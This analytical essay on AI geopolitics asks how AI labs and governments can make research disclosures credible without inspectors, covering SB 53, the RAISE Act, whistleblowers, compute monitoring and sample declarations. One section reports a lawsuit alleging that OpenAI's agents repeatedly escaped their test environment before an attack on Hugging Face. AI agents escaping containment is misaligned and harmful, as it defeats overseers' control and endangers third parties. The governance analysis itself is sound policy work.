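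American officials have their own reasons for caution. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. According to the Los Angeles Times, some in Washington also believe that China has gained from earlier negotiations, including those that led to the 2015 pledge on hacking. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

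#### China's stated research priorities

China has also said, though not as a promise, that its AI research is concentrating on practical uses in industry rather than on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times that many Americans in the field find this hard to believe and wonder whether it is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere".

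Most insiders, according to the newspaper, think Beijing's guidance to Chinese companies reflects its real intentions. This is a sensible reason to believe the claim, because false guidance would misdirect China's own industry. Chinese companies also have much less money than their American competitors. In May, OpenAI was worth close to $800 billion, while leading listed Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion. None of this rules out a smaller secret programme.

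Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China has chosen to stay out of the race. He notes that heads of Chinese laboratories have complained openly about lacking computing power. If he is right, China's statement may describe its present research accurately but be a poor guide to what it would do with more chips.

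## What makes a false disclosure costly when no inspector comes?

Washington can't send inspectors to look for a secret Chinese AGI programme, and Beijing can't audit OpenAI, but each can still consider what would happen to a rival that lied. A state or firm determined to win the race will tell the truth only if the likelihood and consequences of exposure outweigh what it would gain by lying. Without inspectors, the chance of exposure depends on prosecutors, employees and the traces that secret work leaves elsewhere.

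### Penalties at home

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted on 29 September 2025, makes some false statements about AI safety illegal. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

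Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. They must also follow it, so what companies promised voluntarily in Seoul in 2024 is now partly a legal duty. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of the model's catastrophic risks.

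Under SB 53, a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exception while revising the bill, according to the California Assembly. A company that honestly changed its plans would probably qualify, but one that sincerely believed in safeguards it had never tested might not, because its belief was unreasonable.

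The bill for New York's RAISE Act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats California's ban on false statements almost word for word. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
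|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Who receives safety reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | For some employees | None in the Act |

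The fines are small, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. If the chance of exposure were one in ten, the expected fine for one lie would be $100,000. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed fines of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In both states the penalties apply only to large developers, although the ban on lying about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones.

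Neither law requires companies to announce their research plans, which is a more basic limitation for a rival. A company could give a false date for building an automated researcher without breaking either law, unless the lie also concerned catastrophic risk. The public reports are due when a company releases a model, so they don't cover models that only its own staff use. Large developers must regularly give the state a summary of the risks from internal use, but these summaries are confidential.

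A ban on false statements can also encourage the vague wording already common in safety frameworks. New York asks companies to describe their methods "in detail" in their frameworks, which might help if the new office insists on that detail.

Governments face no comparable penalty. Both laws exclude risks arising from the federal government's lawful activity, so a misleading Pentagon research plan would violate neither law.

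### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The case matters to rivals because it partly concerns what OpenAI said about its internal research. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment.

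The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One maximum fine under SB 53 equals 400 such penalties. But Bonta also wants the court to take away any profits OpenAI made from the practices and order it to change them, which could be far more expensive. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

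A prosecutor can demand documents that no competitor could obtain. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but his office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The investigation also began after a victim noticed an attack, whereas a false research plan may leave nobody with a reason to complain.

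California had a financial reason to be lenient. Investment in AI companies, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which makes the threat of enforcement more believable, but another attorney general might choose differently. Private groups are also trying to enforce the law. In November four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against five AI companies. They want a court order rather than fines.

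### Employees who know the truth

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and may not use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

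Legislators removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed. Other employees must rely on an older California law. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper or a competitor, and employees' reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests. A rival would therefore benefit only if the authorities acted publicly or someone risked talking to reporters, as people who knew about OpenAI's Superalignment team did in 2024.

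A lie is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The chance falls to about 10 per cent if only ten people know, or if 100 know but fear reduces each one's chance of reporting it to 0.1 per cent. A company can therefore make exposure less likely by limiting how many people know, and a government can do so by making those who know afraid to report it.

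Fear deters insiders from speaking out more strongly in a closed state, where they have no independent court or newspaper to turn to. Since 2023, China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data related to national security even if they are not classified. A Chinese scientist who wanted to expose a secret programme might have to flee abroad and leave relatives behind. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until a defector described it.

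Democracies also punish people who reveal military secrets. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre, described its weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. But an American insider can usually take a complaint about secret work to Congress or an inspector general without telling a foreigner. An American company's lie is therefore likely to come out sooner than a Chinese company's, which makes an exchange of unverified promises between the two countries lopsided.

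In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage proposes paying people anywhere in the world who expose false claims about AI, much as American financial regulators pay for tips about fraud. His examples include insiders reporting a secret data centre built with black-market chips or a laboratory that shows auditors the wrong model. He acknowledges that rewards could encourage people to invent stories or leak dangerous technology, and could put military whistleblowers at great risk. A reward would probably motivate an engineer at a private company more than one at a guarded military institute, who might never get to collect it.

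### Traces outside the laboratory

A large AI project needs chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can often see. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that states can use satellites and intelligence to learn the "broad shape" of a rival's investment in computing and power. They can't reliably learn what calculations the chips are doing.

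The table shows how visible a training run would be at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the California and New York laws cover a developer. The figures are based on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, roughly like a leading chip of 2023.

| Chips | Electricity | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days |
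| 14,000 | 20 megawatts | 207 days |
| 500 | 0.7 megawatts | 16 years |

The largest of these sites would use as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes, so a government could hardly hide it from satellites. The smallest could fit in part of an office building. The site's owner couldn't train a very large model there but could test a new training method or adapt an existing model for hacking.

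Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, and better methods reduce the number of operations a model needs. Harack and colleagues also assume, as a pessimistic case, that companies can divide training among several smaller data centres with little loss of efficiency. These three changes would make a secret project harder to spot from its size.

Sales records can help show where chips went. But Brundage noted in 2024 that the American agency that tracks illicit use of chips abroad was so underfunded that journalists were filling some of the gaps. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign suppliers' records will also contain less about its projects. He argues that without good tracking of computing power, rivals will stay suspicious of any large organisation, even one that has shown some of its projects to be harmless.

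Changes in publishing and hiring can also reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. A similar silence from AI companies would reveal less today, because they already keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons. Job advertisements may show that a company is moving into robotics or biology, but a government can transfer people from its own institutes without advertising.

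Spies and intercepted messages can sometimes reveal a false disclosure that other evidence does not. But a government that learns of a lie from a spy may have to keep quiet to protect the spy. It can adjust its own plans but may be unable to convince its allies, so the liar escapes much of the penalty.

Research is hardest to notice when it uses equipment a rival already knows about. In August 2026, OpenAI moved computing power from its Astra models to others with little change in the total. A company could move computing power from declared research to a secret project with just as little change.

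### Small steps, announced in advance

Rivals can also limit what they lose if they are deceived. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for Cold War enemies to do this. One state announces a small concession, explains that it is meant to reduce tension and invites the other to respond in some way. It then makes the concession on the announced date, even if the rival has promised nothing. Osgood wanted the early steps to be small enough that the state could still defend itself if the rival did nothing. The state would continue for a while without a response but make larger concessions only if the rival matched the earlier ones.

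The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that President Kennedy's June 1963 promise about nuclear tests in the atmosphere was a step of this kind. Khrushchev responded by announcing that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers, and within two months the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. The episode is encouraging but not conclusive, because both governments already wanted a test ban and were shifting from bombers to missiles.

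Brundage suggests sharing information about AI a little at a time, in return for similar information. Two governments might start by exchanging descriptions of how they test models, then move on to past results, and only later reveal planned work.

Suppose a government would lose 10 if it made all its concessions at once and its rival cheated. If it made them in ten equal monthly steps and stopped after two went unmatched, it would lose only 2. But if the rival pretended to match each step and the government took six months to find out, it would lose about 6. Each side therefore needs to check the other's last step before taking its next, which for some research could take years. A patient deceiver might also match several small steps honestly to obtain a large concession at the end. Kennedy could have resumed testing, but some disclosures can't be reversed, such as a laboratory's explanation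 of a new method to its rival.

### A declaration that a rival could use

The wording of a declaration affects how soon a lie comes to light. A vague one might read:

> In 2027 the company will pursue advanced AI responsibly. It will invest substantially in safety, does not currently plan to build dangerous systems, and may adjust its approach as circumstances change.

The company could do almost anything and still claim to have kept its word. "Substantially" could mean any amount, and "currently" covers only the day of publication. A more useful declaration, for an imaginary company that has already trained large models, might contain these clauses:

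1. During 2027 the company will research AI agents that plan and run chemistry experiments. About 60 researchers will work on this.
2. By 31 March it will publish the 40 tasks on which it will test the agents, and the score that would count as success.
3. On 30 June it will open a data centre at a stated address, with 14,000 chips of a stated model and a power supply of 20 megawatts. It will use no other chips to train AI in 2027.
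4. By 30 September it will publish the agents' results on all 40 tasks, including the failures.
5. During 2027 neither the company nor its contractors will train a new model with more than 10²⁶ operations, train any model to break into computers, or let an agent change its own training without a person's approval. This includes models that the company does not intend to release.
6. The company is doing none of this excluded work today. It is keeping three other projects confidential, and none of them involves excluded work.
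7. It will give 60 days' notice before starting any excluded work. It will report a missed date or a cancelled task within seven days, with the reason, and keep every version of this declaration online.

Anyone can check on 31 March whether the company has published its tasks. It has to publish them before it has the results, so it can't choose an easier test afterwards, as OpenAI could when it announced its research intern.

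The data centre in the third clause makes one of the promises in the fifth more believable. At the speed assumed earlier, 14,000 chips would need 207 days of continuous work to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only 184 days of 2027 remain after 30 June. The company couldn't finish the training run it had ruled out that year without more or faster chips than it had declared. A rival that confirmed the site's size would therefore have some evidence about calculations it couldn't see, though it would still have to worry about rented or hidden chips.

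The other two exclusions don't have this support. A few hundred chips might be enough to train a model for hacking, so a rival would depend mainly on insiders to reveal the training.

The sixth clause helps separate a lie from a change of plan. If a leaked document later showed that excluded work was under way when the company signed, the company couldn't claim that circumstances had changed. By counting its confidential projects, the company also admits that the public list is incomplete, without revealing what those projects are.

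The seventh clause is stricter than SB 53, which allows a company to announce a change in its framework up to 30 days after making it. But 60 days' notice is useful only to a rival that can respond in that time. A government that needed a year to build up its own programme would want longer notice.

A company would have reasons to refuse such a declaration because it would tell competitors where its research is going and how much computing power it has. A defence ministry would probably not publish the address of a military data centre. It could instead give the total number of chips across all its sites, but satellites would then be less useful for checking the figure.

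### The case for inspection and open research

Harack and colleagues argue that states may miss agreements that both would want because neither can check whether the other is complying. Promises and outside traces can't solve this for rules about computing, they say, because the evidence is inside the machines. Their report, to which Brundage contributed, estimates which agreements states could verify:

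| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
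| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One proposed scheme for regulating data centres would install simple verification devices alongside the chips. The states would also set up a data centre whose hardware and software they had all checked. It could process sensitive information for the verifiers without revealing it to a rival.

The five-year figure is a judgement, since nobody has tried the scheme on this scale. It is more credible because Harack and colleagues assumed difficult conditions, such as rapid improvements in algorithms and the use of AI by armies and spies. Governments may not make the serious effort required. The researchers are much less hopeful about mobile weapons, for which technical and political obstacles would remain.

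In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. A reader of the announcement quotes Plan A's requirement that "the ideas themselves" be "totally transparent to the public". A laboratory could still lie about its work, but it would have to keep its real ideas secret while everyone else's were public.

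The same reader objects that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then no longer prevent a catastrophe. The reader would do almost the reverse of Plan A. Only researchers with security clearance would have access to advanced knowledge, and the United States and China would station officials and scientists in each other's laboratories.

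Another reader objects that, under that alternative, both governments would know about any breakthrough, and either could use it in a covert project that the other couldn't see. A defender of Plan A adds in a reply that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a dangerous system will need a lot of computing power. One reader estimates that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If so, a small laboratory is unlikely to make the critical discovery alone, and rivals could publish their ideas and concentrate on watching data centres. But if the estimate is wrong, publication could help many people build a dangerous system, and even good inspections of data centres might miss them.

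### Before the inspectors arrive

Harack and colleagues estimate that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute. In the meantime, states and companies will have to make decisions about each other's research, and they could use that time to test verification tools, as Brundage suggests. His model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Opening all research would not require these tools, but it would give away the leader's advantage, so the leader has a strong reason to refuse.

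Declarations made now could also give later inspectors something to check. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Samples taken by the agency's inspectors indicated that it had done so several times. Without the declaration, the samples would have been evidence of plutonium work but not evidence that North Korea had lied about it. Inspectors of AI companies could similarly compare old declarations with chip sales, electricity bills and computer records, if the records still existed. SB 53 requires companies that redact a published document to keep the unredacted version for five years, which is about as long as Harack and colleagues think the verification tools will take to develop.

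The prospect of later inspection could discourage lies today. Suppose a liar has a one-in-ten chance of exposure now, an even chance of facing inspectors within five years, and a 60 per cent chance that those inspectors will uncover a lie that has survived until then. The total chance of exposure is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 37 per cent

In the earlier example, where a successful lie gained the racer 3, the loss needed to deter lying would fall from 30 to about 8. This would not deter a racer that expected to win before the inspectors came.

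A state that had made false declarations would have a new reason to keep inspectors out, which could make it harder to agree on inspections. Negotiators could reduce this problem by giving everyone a few months to correct old declarations without penalty before inspections began.
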